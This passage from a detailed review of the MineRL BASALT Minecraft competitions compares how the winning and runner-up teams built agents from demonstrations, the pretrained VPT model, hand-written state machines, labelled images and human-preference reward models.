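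Later accounts also somewhat overstate Obsidian's result. Stanford HAI reports that the team placed first in an "Imitation Learning category", which is not among the prizes the organisers list. Garg, in the code release for *IQ-Learn*, says it placed first among entries that used only recorded demonstrations and second overall. The leaderboard supports this version. He also says that IQ-Learn competed with human-in-the-loop methods, but according to Shah and colleagues, none of the top teams used live human feedback. KAIROS used images that people had labelled beforehand.

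IQ-Learn can't be credited with all of obsidian's improvement over the baseline, because the team also changed the network, its inputs, the training data and the rule for ending an episode. It is unclear how much data they used, since Stanford AI Lab mentions 20 to 40 demonstrations, fewer than AIcrowd supplied. A fair test of the algorithm would compare it with an agent trained by behavioural cloning with the same LSTM, inputs, data and threshold for ending an episode, but the organisers report no such comparison. NotYourRL's submitted agent also learned by imitation, but it used a different algorithm, and the organisers don't mention an LSTM. It averaged 0.55, too close to obsidian's 0.61 to show that either was better. Careful imitation could clearly beat the baseline in 2021, but it may not have needed IQ-Learn.

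## Fine-tuning a pretrained Minecraft model in 2022

In 2021, imitation agents had to learn everything about Minecraft from 40 to 80 recordings per task, even basic skills such as walking around a tree. In 2022 the organisers gave every team VPT, a model that had already learned to play from about 70,000 hours of internet video. The simplest way to use VPT was to fine-tune it by behavioural cloning on the task recordings, as the organisers did for their baseline. That agent averaged -0.32, below eight of the eleven listed teams. UniTeam and voggite, which placed second and third, also imitated the demonstrators, but they left VPT unchanged and built something smaller on top of it.

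### How VPT learned from internet video

Behavioural cloning needs the player's actions as well as the images, but internet videos contain only the images. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore trained a separate network, an inverse dynamics model, to work out the actions. It receives the frames before and after each moment, so it can identify an action by its effect. If the whole view slides to the right, for instance, the player probably moved the mouse to the left. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, which requires guessing what the player is trying to achieve. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth of the data that behavioural cloning did.

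Baker and colleagues paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. The model takes in 128 frames (6.4 seconds) at a time and outputs an action for each frame. On recordings not used in training, it got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. The model has no later frames to use at the end of a clip, so they moved the window along each video in steps and kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames. They later found that agents gained little once the inverse dynamics model had been trained on about 100 hours of play, which would have cost around $2,000.

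Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of video by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Many of the videos had a channel logo or the player's face in a corner, or showed a different game mode. They used a classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images to select the stretches without these problems, about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled these stretches with actions, and they trained a policy on them by ordinary behavioural cloning. The largest version of the policy has half a billion parameters and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics cards.

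Idle frames caused problems even with this much data, as they had in 2021. The contractors pressed nothing in 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in more than 95%. Baker and colleagues deleted the idle frames, as team obsidian had.

### What the model could do

VPT first shrinks each screen image to 128 × 128 pixels, and a convolutional network turns the image into a list of numbers. Four transformer blocks then combine this list with information from the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. They output another list of numbers, called an embedding, which compactly describes what is on the screen and what has happened in that time. The embedding has 1,024 entries in the smallest version of VPT. Two small networks at the end, called "heads", convert it into probabilities for keyboard and mouse actions. UniTeam and voggite both built their agents on these embeddings.

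Without further training, VPT chops down trees, swims, crosses rough ground and occasionally crafts something. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. VPT has no input for a goal. It does whatever a typical player in the videos might do next, so a team that wants it to build a waterfall has to change the model or add something to it.

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained model on about 420 hours of recordings of contractors building simple houses from scratch. The model then made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools. After fine-tuning on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning, it crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to craft one. However, the reinforcement learning required a hand-written reward for each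 item on the way to the pickaxe, and the BASALT tasks have no reward function.

### The organisers' baseline

For the baseline, the organisers fine-tuned VPT separately on each task's demonstrations. Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 agents could get around in the Minecraft world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The baseline's scores fit this description, as its lead over the random agent was smaller on the tasks that involve more building (1.37 on FindCave, 1.06 on MakeWaterfall, 0.95 on the animal pen and 0.74 on the house).

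Shu Ishida, who built voggite's agent, watched the baseline play and describes its failures in his doctoral thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024). He writes that it was fairly good at exploring for caves, but at a dead end it tended to start digging, which FindCave's rules did not allow as a way to find a cave. It also had trouble retracing its steps.

In the waterfall task, the agent emptied its bucket at random places and went on exploring. A demonstrator climbs the mountain with a full bucket, pours the water, and then climbs down to get a good view. The screen mostly shows a hillside close up both ways, so the main clue to which way to go is whether the bucket in the small row of items on the screen is full or empty. Ishida thinks it is hard for a network to learn two opposite behaviours from such a small detail. VPT's memory helps only briefly, because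 6.4 seconds after pouring the water, the agent no longer has any frames from before the pour.

The animal pen task has more stages, and the baseline wandered and placed fences in scattered places. Ishida suggests that the baseline could not tell from a few seconds of play which stage it was in, so recordings from different stages gave it conflicting examples of what to do.

Some of VPT's earlier behavior also survived fine-tuning. UniTeam's members fine-tuned VPT on 100 cave recordings and found that the resulting agents often began by chopping down trees (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*). They attribute this to training data from an earlier competition about finding diamonds. But Baker and colleagues trained VPT on videos of survival mode, where players start with nothing and need wood for their first tools, so those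 videos would explain the behavior just as well.

### How UniTeam's agent copied the demonstrators

UniTeam, from the University of Eastern Finland and Bielefeld University, built an agent without training a policy. The agent searches the demonstrations for a moment resembling its current situation and does what the demonstrator did next.

1. Before the agent plays, run the demonstrations through VPT. For every frame, store the embedding and the action that the demonstrator took.
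2. When the agent starts, compute the embedding of its current situation and find the stored embedding closest to it.
3. Copy the demonstrator's actions from that frame onwards, one per frame.
4. After each action, compare the agent's new embedding with the next one in the recording. If they have drifted too far apart, go back to step 2.
5. If the agent has followed the same recording for 128 frames, go back to step 2 anyway.

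To measure how far apart two embeddings x and y are, UniTeam uses the L1 distance, which adds up the differences between their entries:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₁₀₂₄ − y₁₀₂₄|

The retrospective describes the limit in step 4 as a fixed threshold. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a relative limit, based on how much the distance has grown since the last search. It gives a factor of 2.0 for the agent that the BASALT judges saw, which presumably means that the agent searches again once the distance has doubled.

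Suppose an embedding has only three entries, and the agent's is (2, 5, 1). One recording contains a frame with the embedding (2, 4, 1), at a distance of 1, and another contains (6, 5, 0), at a distance of 5. The agent picks the closer one, in which a demonstrator is walking across a field towards a hill, and starts walking too. A second later, the agent's embedding is (3, 4, 2) and the recording's is (3, 5, 2). The distance is still 1, so the agent keeps copying it. Then the agent bumps into a tree that was not in the demonstrator's way. Its embedding is now (4, 4, 2), while the recording's is (2, 5, 2). The distance has risen to 3, more than twice the original 1, so the agent searches again and may find a recording of someone walking into a tree.

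Copying recorded play avoids two of the weaknesses of behavioural cloning. If half the demonstrators walked around a pond to the left and half to the right, a cloned policy assigns each direction about a 50% probability and may switch between them from one frame to the next. UniTeam's agent follows one person for up to 6.4 seconds, so it doesn't switch between demonstrators during that time. Copying also helps with rare actions, because an agent that copies the right stretch of a recording will pour the water when the demonstrator did.

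### Where copying breaks down

The agent repeats the demonstrator's keypresses and mouse movements, which don't always have the same effect in a different place. On open ground, a small difference in position hardly matters. When building a wall, the same difference can put a block in the wrong place, and every block after it too. A new search may not help, since the closest match may come from someone building a house of a different size. The embedding covers only the last few seconds, so it contains little information about the plan the agent was following before. UniTeam's scores are consistent with this. It had the best score of any team on FindCave, 0.56, but scored only 0.02 on the animal pen, 0.04 on the house and -0.10 on the waterfall. (The scores for the pen and the house were still the second best, after GoUp's.)

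A drawback of the relative threshold is that the agent can spend longer copying a poor match than a good one. After an almost perfect match, a slight deviation is enough to double the distance and trigger a new search, but after a poor match the distance has to grow a lot first. The limit of 128 frames stops the agent from following any one match for more than 6.4 seconds.

The agent also copies people's mistakes and detours. Malato and colleagues saw it walk up to a cave, turn around, search again, and return to the same cave. They think the demonstrators may have turned away from caves with monsters in them. The agent's performance also depended on which recordings it used. In one test, it did worse with 50 recordings than with 25, but a different set of 50 raised its success rate by 20%.

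### What UniTeam's later tests found

UniTeam's members later measured how often their agent found a cave, which the judges' comparisons could not show. In both papers, they used 100 of the 5,466 FindCave recordings and tested the agent in 20 worlds chosen because they contained caves. An episode counted as a success if the agent spent more than five seconds in a cave. They turned off the action that ends an episode, so the agent did not have to recognise that it had finished. In one successful episode, an agent with 25 recordings walked into a cave after about 15 seconds and wandered inside until something killed it.

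| Agent | Success rate, 2023 paper | Success rate, 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam's search method | 40% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, small | 15% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, medium | 25% | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuned VPT, large | 30% | 23.5% |
| GAIL | 0% | 0% |

GAIL is a form of the adversarial imitation described in the previous section. An appendix to the 2023 paper gives a much higher success rate for the search method, 90% with 100 recordings. The evaluation procedure is supposed to be the same, and Malato and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 2024 result supports the lower figure.

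The lead over fine-tuned VPT is not very secure. In 2024, each agent played the 20 worlds three times, or about 60 episodes. Success rates of 43.3% and 33.4% therefore correspond to 26 and 20 successes, a gap that could easily be luck. Malato and colleagues also acknowledge that the fine-tuned models would probably have done better with all 5,466 recordings. The human judges' ratings are stronger evidence of a lead, at least over the organisers' fine-tuned baseline, because they rated UniTeam 0.99 above it on FindCave.

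The search method was quicker to set up. On one graphics card, Malato and colleagues needed 32 minutes to encode the 100 recordings, whereas fine-tuning VPT took between 108 and 212 minutes, depending on the model's size. They could also give the agent a new task by swapping the recordings, without retraining. But the agent has to search the stored frames as it plays. At an average of 60 seconds each, 100 recordings contain about 120,000 frames, and the full FindCave dataset contains about 6.5 million.

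They also tried different values for the two settings that trigger a new search. Some values looked better than the competition agent's in a single test world, but a limit of 32 frames and a factor of 1.0 again gave a success rate of 43.3% across all 20 worlds, so the apparent improvement did not carry over.

### How voggite divided tasks into stages

Voggite kept behavioural cloning but reduced the computation it needed. Most of the computation in fine-tuning VPT goes into running and updating its large network repeatedly on the same images. Voggite instead ran all the demonstrations through VPT once, saved the embeddings, and trained a small policy network to predict the demonstrator's action from an embedding. Because VPT did not change, the team could reuse the embeddings and try new ideas quickly.

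The team also gave rare actions, such as pouring the water, more weight in training. If a frame with pouring counts w times as much as the others, a network that cannot tell when to pour will learn to do so with probability

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

where p is the share of frames in which the demonstrators pour. An average waterfall recording has 1,680 frames, so p is 1/1,680 if the player pours in only one of them. With a weight of 10, the probability is then about 0.6% per frame, ten times the unweighted figure. With a weight of 1,680, it is about 50%, and the agent would pour its water almost immediately. Weighting therefore makes a rare action more likely, but the network still has to learn when to take it.

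voggite handled the stages of a task with what it called trigger actions. After the agent pours the water, for example, it should stop climbing and go down to take the waterfall's picture. Ishida wrote these rules by hand and specified how the agent's action probabilities should change after each trigger. Once the agent starts building something, for instance, the program lowers the probability of walking forward so the agent is less likely to wander off. The program can keep a record of a trigger long after it has dropped out of VPT's 6.4-second memory.

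The waterfall task suits this approach because one action separates its two stages. Voggite scored 0.43 on it, behind only GoUp, while the baseline scored -0.23. On the animal pen task, voggite scored -0.20, about the same as the baseline's -0.19. Placing the first fence does not show whether the pen is closed or has any animals in it. A trigger also depends only on what the agent did, not on whether it worked, so an agent that empties its bucket into a hole will still go off to photograph the waterfall.

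Voggite scored 0.21 on FindCave, clearly better than the baseline's -0.43, and -0.18 on the house task, a smaller improvement. Its average of 0.06 is close to UniTeam's 0.13, so the order of second and third place is uncertain. Milani and colleagues do not report how the agents performed with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much of voggite's improvement came from the triggers and how much from the weights or the smaller network.

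### How much VPT contributed

The 2022 leaderboard doesn't show how much VPT improved the agents, because the organisers did not include a baseline trained from scratch. Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest that VPT helped a lot with basic skills. After training on the recordings of contractors building houses, models that started from VPT were far better at collecting and crafting things than one that started from scratch. Only models pretrained on the full 70,000 hours of video learned to make stone tools.

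A good pretrained model was not enough to do well in BASALT. All the 2022 entries that Milani and colleagues describe in detail used VPT, yet their average scores ranged from -0.38 to 0.73, largely because the teams used it differently. KABasalt and KAIROS, which set out to combine VPT with human preferences, finished slightly below the baseline. In UniTeam's tests, GAIL never found a cave in 22 hours of training, even with VPT's embeddings as input.

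Teams may also have had too little computing power to fine-tune VPT well. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned it on the house-building recordings using 16 A100 graphics cards for about six hours, equivalent to about 96 hours on one card. BASALT teams also had 96 hours, but for all four tasks together and on one K80, a much older and slower card. Milani and colleagues say in *BEDD* that VPT's size makes it difficult to fine-tune. Their code for future researchers instead trains a policy on VPT's embeddings. They credit this idea to the success of a 2022 entry and link to voggite's code.

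The videos may also have prepared VPT better for exploring than for building. Baker and colleagues kept only footage of survival mode, leaving out creative mode, in which players have unlimited materials and often build elaborate things. The house task is closer to creative mode in that it supplies plenty of materials. GoUp, which won by a wide margin, used a fine-tuned VPT model only to move its agent around and wrote code to do the building.

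## Hand-written state machines with learned perception

KAIROS and GoUp, which won BASALT in 2021 and 2022, both wrote much of their agents' behaviour by hand. They split each task into subtasks, such as finding a building site and putting up a fence. They trained neural networks to recognise what was on the screen and to move the agent around, and wrote ordinary code for the rest. A state machine connected these parts, running one subtask at a time and switching to another when a set condition held.

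KAIROS's state machine for FindCave is the simplest example. The agent explores until a network classifies the screen image as the inside of a cave, and then a short hand-written script makes it throw the snowball that ends the episode. The organisers' baseline had to learn this rare action from the recordings.

### How KAIROS's agent recognised its surroundings

KAIROS had four members, from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) explain that the team considered ordinary reinforcement learning infeasible without a reward function and with only four days of computing. Behavioural cloning worked poorly with so few recordings. They also tried GAIL, the adversarial method that later failed in UniTeam's tests,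 and found it impractical. So they used machine learning to recognise situations and navigate, and programmed the rest.

The team trained an image classifier to recognise situations, using 81,888 hand-labelled frames from the official demonstrations. A small program showed one frame at a time, and the person labelling pressed the key for the right label to move to the next. At one second per frame, labelling them all would have taken almost 23 hours.

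The rules left teams few other ways to get labelled images. Minecraft could have generated any number of them automatically, because the game's internal data include the position of every block and animal. But when someone asked in the comments on *BASALT*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, whether a team could train a tree recogniser on such images, one of the organisers replied that it could not.

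The labels cover twelve situations (the team calls them "states") plus "none".

| Label | What the frame shows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing relevant | 54.47% |
| has_animals | Pigs, horses, cows, sheep or chickens | 9.38% |
| has_open_space | Flat ground of about 6 × 6 blocks | 7.33% |
| facing_wall | A wall too high to jump | 4.55% |
| has_mountain | A whole mountain, usually far away | 4.38% |
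| good_pen_view | A pen with animals | 4.12% |
| at_the_top | A cliff, seen from a mountain top | 3.97% |
| danger_ahead | A large body of water | 3.83% |
| good_waterfall_view | Water | 3.16% |
| good_house_view | A house | 2.58% |
| has_cave | A cave, from outside | 1.39% |
| inside_cave | A cave, from inside | 1.29% |
| animals_inside_pen | Animals in a pen, with the agent among them | 0.81% |

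(The shares add up to 101.26%, presumably because a frame could have more than one label.)

The classifier labels the whole image. An object detector would also have shown where an animal was, but the team decided against one because the images were only 64 × 64 pixels. They chose labels that could serve several tasks. For example, has_open_space identifies a good site for either a pen or a house.

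More than half the frames have the label "none", whereas fewer than 700 show animals inside a pen. A network trained on such data can make few mistakes while almost never predicting the rare labels. To counter this, the team sampled label i during training with probability

P(i) = 1 − Nᵢ/M

where Nᵢ is the number of frames with that label and M is the total. This gives 0.46 for "none" and 0.99 for animals_inside_pen. The thirteen values add up to about 12, so they can only be relative weights. Rescaled to add up to 1, they mean that the training program picks "none" about 4% of the time and animals_inside_pen about 8%. A single frame of a full pen then comes up roughly 150 times as often as a single frame with nothing in it.

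The drawback, as with voggite's weights for rare actions, is more false alarms. Goecks and colleagues set aside a tenth of the frames for testing but do not report the classifier's accuracy.

### How it estimated its position

An agent that leaves a pen to fetch animals has to find its way back. The rules did not let it read its position from the game. AIcrowd gives the distance to a tree and the blocks all around the agent as examples of banned information. KAIROS therefore estimated the position from the agent's own actions, a method called odometry. After each frame, the program updates its estimate as follows:

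x_new = x + d cos θ

y_new = y + d sin θ

Here θ is the direction the agent faces, and d is the distance it covers in one frame. The program calculates θ by adding up the turns, in degrees, that the agent has chosen. The team took d from the Minecraft Wiki. Players walk at 4.317 metres per second, or 0.216 metres per frame at twenty frames a second. They cover 0.281 metres per frame when sprinting and 0.356 when sprinting and jumping. In MineRL, the agent reaches full speed as soon as it presses the key, so the program can ignore acceleration.

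The position estimate assumes flat ground and a clear path. Goecks and colleagues could not reliably detect when an obstacle was blocking the agent. When one is, the estimated position keeps moving while the agent stands still. Two seconds of walking into a tree add 40 × 0.216, or 8.6 metres, to the error. A Minecraft block is one metre wide, so this exceeds the width of the open space that the agent looks for. The method cannot correct the error later.

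The program also builds a map by marking the agent's estimated position whenever the classifier detects something useful, such as animals or open space. The classifier does not measure distance, so the mark presumably shows where the agent was standing rather than where the animals were.

### How it moved and built

For each task, KAIROS trained a navigation policy by behavioural cloning. According to Shah and colleagues, the team first masked out every action in the demonstrations that was unrelated to movement. The network then only had to learn how people walk around when looking for a cave or a building site, and the recordings contain plenty of examples. Only the scripts use the map and the position estimate; the policy does not, as team member David Watkins (2022) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Mobile Manipulation*.

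The team wrote scripts for subtasks with too few examples to learn from. To build a pen or a house, the agent repeats a human player's actions from one of the demonstrations. In every task, another script gets the agent out of the water when the classifier detects that it is swimming.

### One animal pen, step by step

Suppose the agent starts in a village at position (0, 0), facing north. The navigation policy walks it forward. After 100 frames it reaches (0, 21.6), and two cows appear on the screen. The classifier outputs has_animals, and the program marks the spot on its map. The agent has no pen yet, so it keeps walking. After another 150 frames, at (0, 54), the classifier outputs has_open_space.

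The state machine now switches to the building script, and the agent places fences in the same order as the demonstrator. When the pen is finished, the program looks up the nearest animals on the map. They are 32.4 metres to the south, so the agent turns around and walks for 150 frames. If it had not seen any animals, the navigation policy would have taken over again to search. The agent takes out food, which makes the cows follow it, and walks another 150 frames back to the pen. Once it is inside with the cows, it leaves the pen, moves away, turns around and throws the snowball.

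The agent can fail in many ways. The cows may have wandered off. If the agent catches on the corner of a house for one second on the way back, the program will register its arrival when it is still 4.3 metres short of the pen. The has_animals label does not distinguish between species, although cows and chickens follow different food, and it includes horses, which the 2021 task did not ask for. The task requires the pen to be next to a house, but the published sequence does not check this, and the agent builds on the first open space it recognises.

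KAIROS came third on this task, behind NotYourRL and obsidian, both of which had learned the whole task by imitation.

### GoUp's networks

GoUp's members worked at Fuxi AI Lab, part of the games company NetEase. Milani and colleagues report that the team noticed the same outline in all four tasks, in which the agent walks around, looks for a target such as a cave or a mountain top, and then does what the task requires.

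GoUp moved the agent with a VPT model fine-tuned on the FindCave demonstrations. Milani and colleagues mention no fine-tuning on the other tasks' recordings, so the same model probably moved the agent in all four. People searching for a cave do little except walk and look around, so a model that imitates them should rarely place a block or pour water at the wrong moment. KAIROS had achieved much the same effect by masking actions.

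To find the targets, the team trained separate networks on frames from the demonstrations that they had labelled by hand.

| Target | Type of network | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caves | Object detector | 10,000 | "Cave" and "Hole" |
| Animals | Object detector | 4,000 | The animals that the task asks for |
| Flat ground | Classifier | 10,000 | 5,000 flat, 5,000 not flat |
| Mountain top | Classifier | 1,750 | 250 mountain tops, 1,500 others |

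This makes 25,750 images, less than a third of KAIROS's total. But the 2022 images had 56 times as many pixels, which made object detectors practical. For animals, GoUp fine-tuned YOLOv5, a widely used detector that draws a box around each object and names it. This gave the agent the type and location of each animal it detected, neither of which KAIROS's classifier provided. The cave detector had a separate label for holes, probably because a pit can look like the mouth of a cave. For flat ground, the team fine-tuned MobileNet, a small image classifier.

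### One house, step by step

GoUp's agent starts in or near a village, carrying a large stock of materials. The VPT model walks it around until the classifier recognises flat ground. A single image can be misleading, so a script then tests the site by comparing images from before and after the agent performs a few actions. Milani and colleagues do not list these actions, but walking forward would be an obvious one, since the view hardly changes if something is in the way. KAIROS had no such reliable check.

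If the ground is uneven, the agent digs away blocks or fills gaps. If that doesn't work, it looks for another site.

Once the program has a site, it builds the house in modules. It uses the current image to identify what stage the building has reached, then runs the "macro", or fixed sequence of actions, for that stage. There are macros for pillars, walls and doors.

A macro only works if the agent is facing the right way. If it is five degrees off, a line seven blocks long ends up about 0.6 blocks to the side, enough to put a block in the wrong column. GoUp therefore measured the angle from the image using a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines. It describes a line by two numbers, an angle φ and a distance ρ from the corner of the image. The line consists of all the points (x, y) for which

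ρ = x cos φ + y sin φ

For each pixel that lies on an edge in the image, the program adds a vote to every line that passes through that pixel. The lines with the most votes are the ones visible in the image. For example, the pixels (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2) lie on a horizontal line. At φ = 90°, all three give ρ = 2, so this line gets three votes. At φ = 0°, they give ρ = 0, 1 and 2, which are three different lines with one vote each.

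This works well in Minecraft because the world is made of cubes on a grid. A wall's bottom edge looks level on the screen when the agent faces the wall squarely, and slopes when the agent is turned slightly to one side. Milani and colleagues do not describe the correction in detail, but a script could turn the agent until the edge is level.

When the house is finished, the agent must turn slowly to show the walls and roof before ending the episode. The published description does not cover how GoUp chose materials to suit the village or whether the agent built the same house every time.

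### Where the scripts helped

The table compares each of the two winners with the best of the other teams in the same year, because scores from different years are not comparable.

| Task | KAIROS, 2021 | Best other team, 2021 | GoUp, 2022 | Best other team, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | -0.23 | 1.07 (obsidian) | 0.31 | 0.56 (UniTeam) |
| MakeWaterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 (obsidian) | 1.21 | 0.43 (voggite) |
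| AnimalPen | 0.15 | 1.59 (NotYourRL) | 0.28 | 0.02 (UniTeam) |
| House | -0.06 | 0.18 (mina) | 1.11 | 0.04 (UniTeam) |

KAIROS won the competition on MakeWaterfall alone, and its design suited this task. The navigation policy walks the agent uphill until the classifier outputs at_the_top. A script then places extra blocks to make the waterfall higher, looks down, pours the water, walks the agent forward, turns it around and throws the snowball. The agent only has to recognise the mountain top, and if the classifier mistakes a ledge for one, the agent still makes a waterfall, though a lower one. Errors in the position estimate don't matter because the agent doesn't have to find its way back to anything. The script also guarantees that the agent pours the water and stops where the judges can see it, two steps that cloned agents tended to miss.

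In FindCave, there is almost nothing to script except ending the episode, because the agent mainly has to explore well and recognise a cave. Mistakes also do much more harm here, since a false detection ends the episode while the agent is still outside. If the classifier wrongly output inside_cave in one frame out of a thousand, independently each time, the agent would have a 70% chance of stopping too early within a minute. KAIROS made its agent throw the snowball only when the classifier was confident, which helps, but the classifier had only about 1,050 images of cave interiors to learn from. The team scored -0.23, practically the same as the baseline's -0.26.

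GoUp did better on this task, scoring 0.31 against -0.43 for the 2022 baseline, which also used a fine-tuned VPT model. The cave detector is a likely reason for the difference. However, UniTeam scored higher than GoUp by copying the demonstrators, without any component trained to recognise caves.

Building, by contrast, suits a hand-written program, because once the agent has a flat site, most of what happens next depends on its own actions. A wall needs many exact steps in the right order, and a program can repeat them without mistakes. A network that imitates demonstrators has a harder job, because each recording shows a different house. People who know the game can also explain how to build a wall precisely enough for a program, but few could do the same for recognising a cave. The animal pen falls in between, because the fence stays where the agent puts it but the animals move around.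 GoUp's lead was much smaller on the pen (0.26) than on the house (1.07).

KAIROS also scripted its house but scored no better than average, so scripts alone do not explain GoUp's success with houses. The biggest difference is probably that GoUp's agent checked and adjusted between actions, while KAIROS's agent replayed a recording from start to finish, which any unevenness in the ground could disrupt. GoUp's agent tested and levelled the ground first, corrected its direction, and checked the image to see which stage came next. The image size and the opponents, among other things, had also changed, so the scores cannot prove that these checks were the reason for GoUp's success. But the checks address the same weakness that UniTeam's agent had when it copied building sequences in places that did not quite match.

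KAIROS also won the 2021 prize for the most human-like agent, which the organisers decided by a separate set of comparisons. The agent had learned to walk from human players and replayed their actions when building.

### Whether scripted agents count as progress

Before the first results came in, a LessWrong commenter called the competition less interesting than it had first seemed because teams could use hand-written rules. The commenter could imagine solving MakeWaterfall without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work, and suspected that such methods might succeed on tasks this simple but would not scale to more complex ones. The commenter wrote that the competition would be more interesting if the designers did not know the task in advance.

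The organiser who replied was a bit worried about this too. The organisers had considered how they might solve the tasks with hand-written rules, and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks as a result. The organiser predicted that "heuristics won't suffice either" for the remaining four, unless a team put in so much effort that building a system that learns from demonstrations would have been quicker.

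The commenter picked the right task, since KAIROS's scripts worked well in MakeWaterfall. The organiser's prediction was less accurate, although neither winner relied on rules alone, as both needed trained networks to interpret the screen. The remark about effort also looks fair for 2021, when Obsidian had three weeks, labelled no images and finished only 0.06 behind KAIROS. But in 2022 GoUp finished 0.60 ahead of UniTeam, and the extra work was clearly producing a better agent than any other team had trained.

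The more serious objection is that these agents rely on their designers' understanding of the tasks and have little of their own. Appendix B of the paper by Goecks and colleagues lists the steps of all four KAIROS state machines, only sixteen in total, and a person worked out each one. For example, the agents were instructed to make a "beautiful" waterfall, and KAIROS's agent puts down extra blocks before pouring the water because somebody on the team decided that a higher waterfall would look better. The judges may well have agreed, but the agent cannot find out what people consider beautiful.

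In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues hoped that setting four tasks would discourage such task-specific code, but having to write sixteen steps evidently did little to deter it. Writing a state machine for each task would be much less attractive if there were four hundred tasks.

Each team wrote instructions for building one particular kind of house. That is often easier than writing a program that can tell a good house from a bad one, which neither team did, so the scripts do not show that the tasks had an easy reward function. Such instructions are also less useful than a standard of quality, since they give an agent no way to improve or to cope with situations their author did not foresee.

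In defence of the winners, they did what the rules invited them to do. The proposal allowed any method because the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems. After the first competition, Shah and colleagues still counted it as a benefit of human judging that "any method of solving the task would count as progress". Responding on LessWrong to a suggestion of secret tasks, the organiser argued that when a company deploys an AI system, its designers usually know what it is for, and it would be odd to ban them from using that knowledge.

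By contrast, MineRL Diamond's research track required teams to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge", according to AIcrowd. Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), who organised the 2021 edition, write that such restrictions make a competition harder and can demoralise potential participants. They added a separate track that allowed any solution.

Besides pointing to the rules, Goecks and colleagues argue that splitting the task into subtasks uses human knowledge to make up for scarce data. In their own comparisons, judges rated the agent above one that had learned everything by cloning. The proposal lends their view some support, because it defines "feedback" as any form of information about the designer's intent, and a list of subtasks contains such information. But a person who writes a pen-building script does that part of the task for the agent, which learns nothing from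 it, whereas a person who labels cave images teaches a network something it can apply to caves it has never seen. KAIROS and GoUp did both, so their labelling fits the aims of the competition much better than their scripting.

Some of the design carries over to other problems. Watkins compares KAIROS's agent to a system he had built for robots that navigate buildings. One network moves the robot, like KAIROS's navigation policy, and another, the "goal checker", detects whether it has arrived, like the state classifier. In simulated buildings, he found that a separate goal checker raised the success rate by 20 to 50 percentage points compared with using the movement network to determine when to stop. Without it, the robot tended to stop too early or go past the goal. Cloned BASALT agents had similar trouble ending an episode. His result suggests that separating movement from recognition is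 useful well beyond Minecraft.

Watkins trained his goal checker on hundreds of thousands of images per building, which he generated with the kind of simulator access that BASALT prohibited. His networks struggled to generalise from one building to another. He writes that rule-based methods in robotics work in constrained environments, where the designer can make simplifying assumptions. KAIROS's building scripts, for example, assume flat ground.

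Goecks and colleagues limit their claim similarly, recommending the approach when human experts understand the parts of a task and data from people are scarce. Both conditions held in BASALT in 2021. By 2022, data were far more plentiful, yet the scripted agent won by a larger margin, so understanding the task seems to have mattered more than the lack of data.

An unannounced fifth task would have tested the objection. UniTeam could have given its agent new recordings, and obsidian could have retrained its agent after adjusting a few settings. KAIROS and GoUp could have kept their movement policies and their networks for recognising flat ground, but a programmer would have had to work out the new steps and script them. If the task involved a target not on their lists, someone would also have had to label a few thousand more images.

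## Human labels, preferences and reward models

KAIROS and GoUp had people label images before training. People could also help a BASALT team by recording demonstrations, comparing clips to train a reward model, or giving feedback while the agent was still training (online human feedback). The last two overlap when a team collects comparisons during training. Apart from demonstrations, image labelling was the only one of these methods used in a first-place agent in either year. Shah and colleagues report that none of the top teams in 2021 used online human feedback.

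The organisers had hoped that teams would make more use of human feedback. On its 2021 page, AIcrowd suggested that teams first train an agent on demonstrations, so that it did more than spin around at random, and then improve it with comparisons. Corrections could fix particular faults, such as when a person pointed out that a waterfall agent had just walked past a good place to pour its water. But during the organisers' retraining, a program might have to wait a few hours for a contractor to become available, and it had to cope with delays on the remote connection. The organisers said that they might release a baseline that learned from comparisons, but the one they entered in 2022 again learned only from demonstrations.

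### How comparisons become a reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the network gives to the frames of clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training minimises the average of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

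Suppose clip A shows an agent walking up to a cave and clip B shows it circling in a field. The untrained network gives A a total of 0 and B a total of 1, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of being preferred. If a person picks A, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.3, and training raises A's total and lowers B's. Once A's total is 2 and B's is 0, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If A is two seconds long, it has 40 frames, so a total of 2 means an average reward of 0.05 per frame. Training therefore turns a single judgement about a whole clip into a reward for each frame, which reinforcement learning needs.

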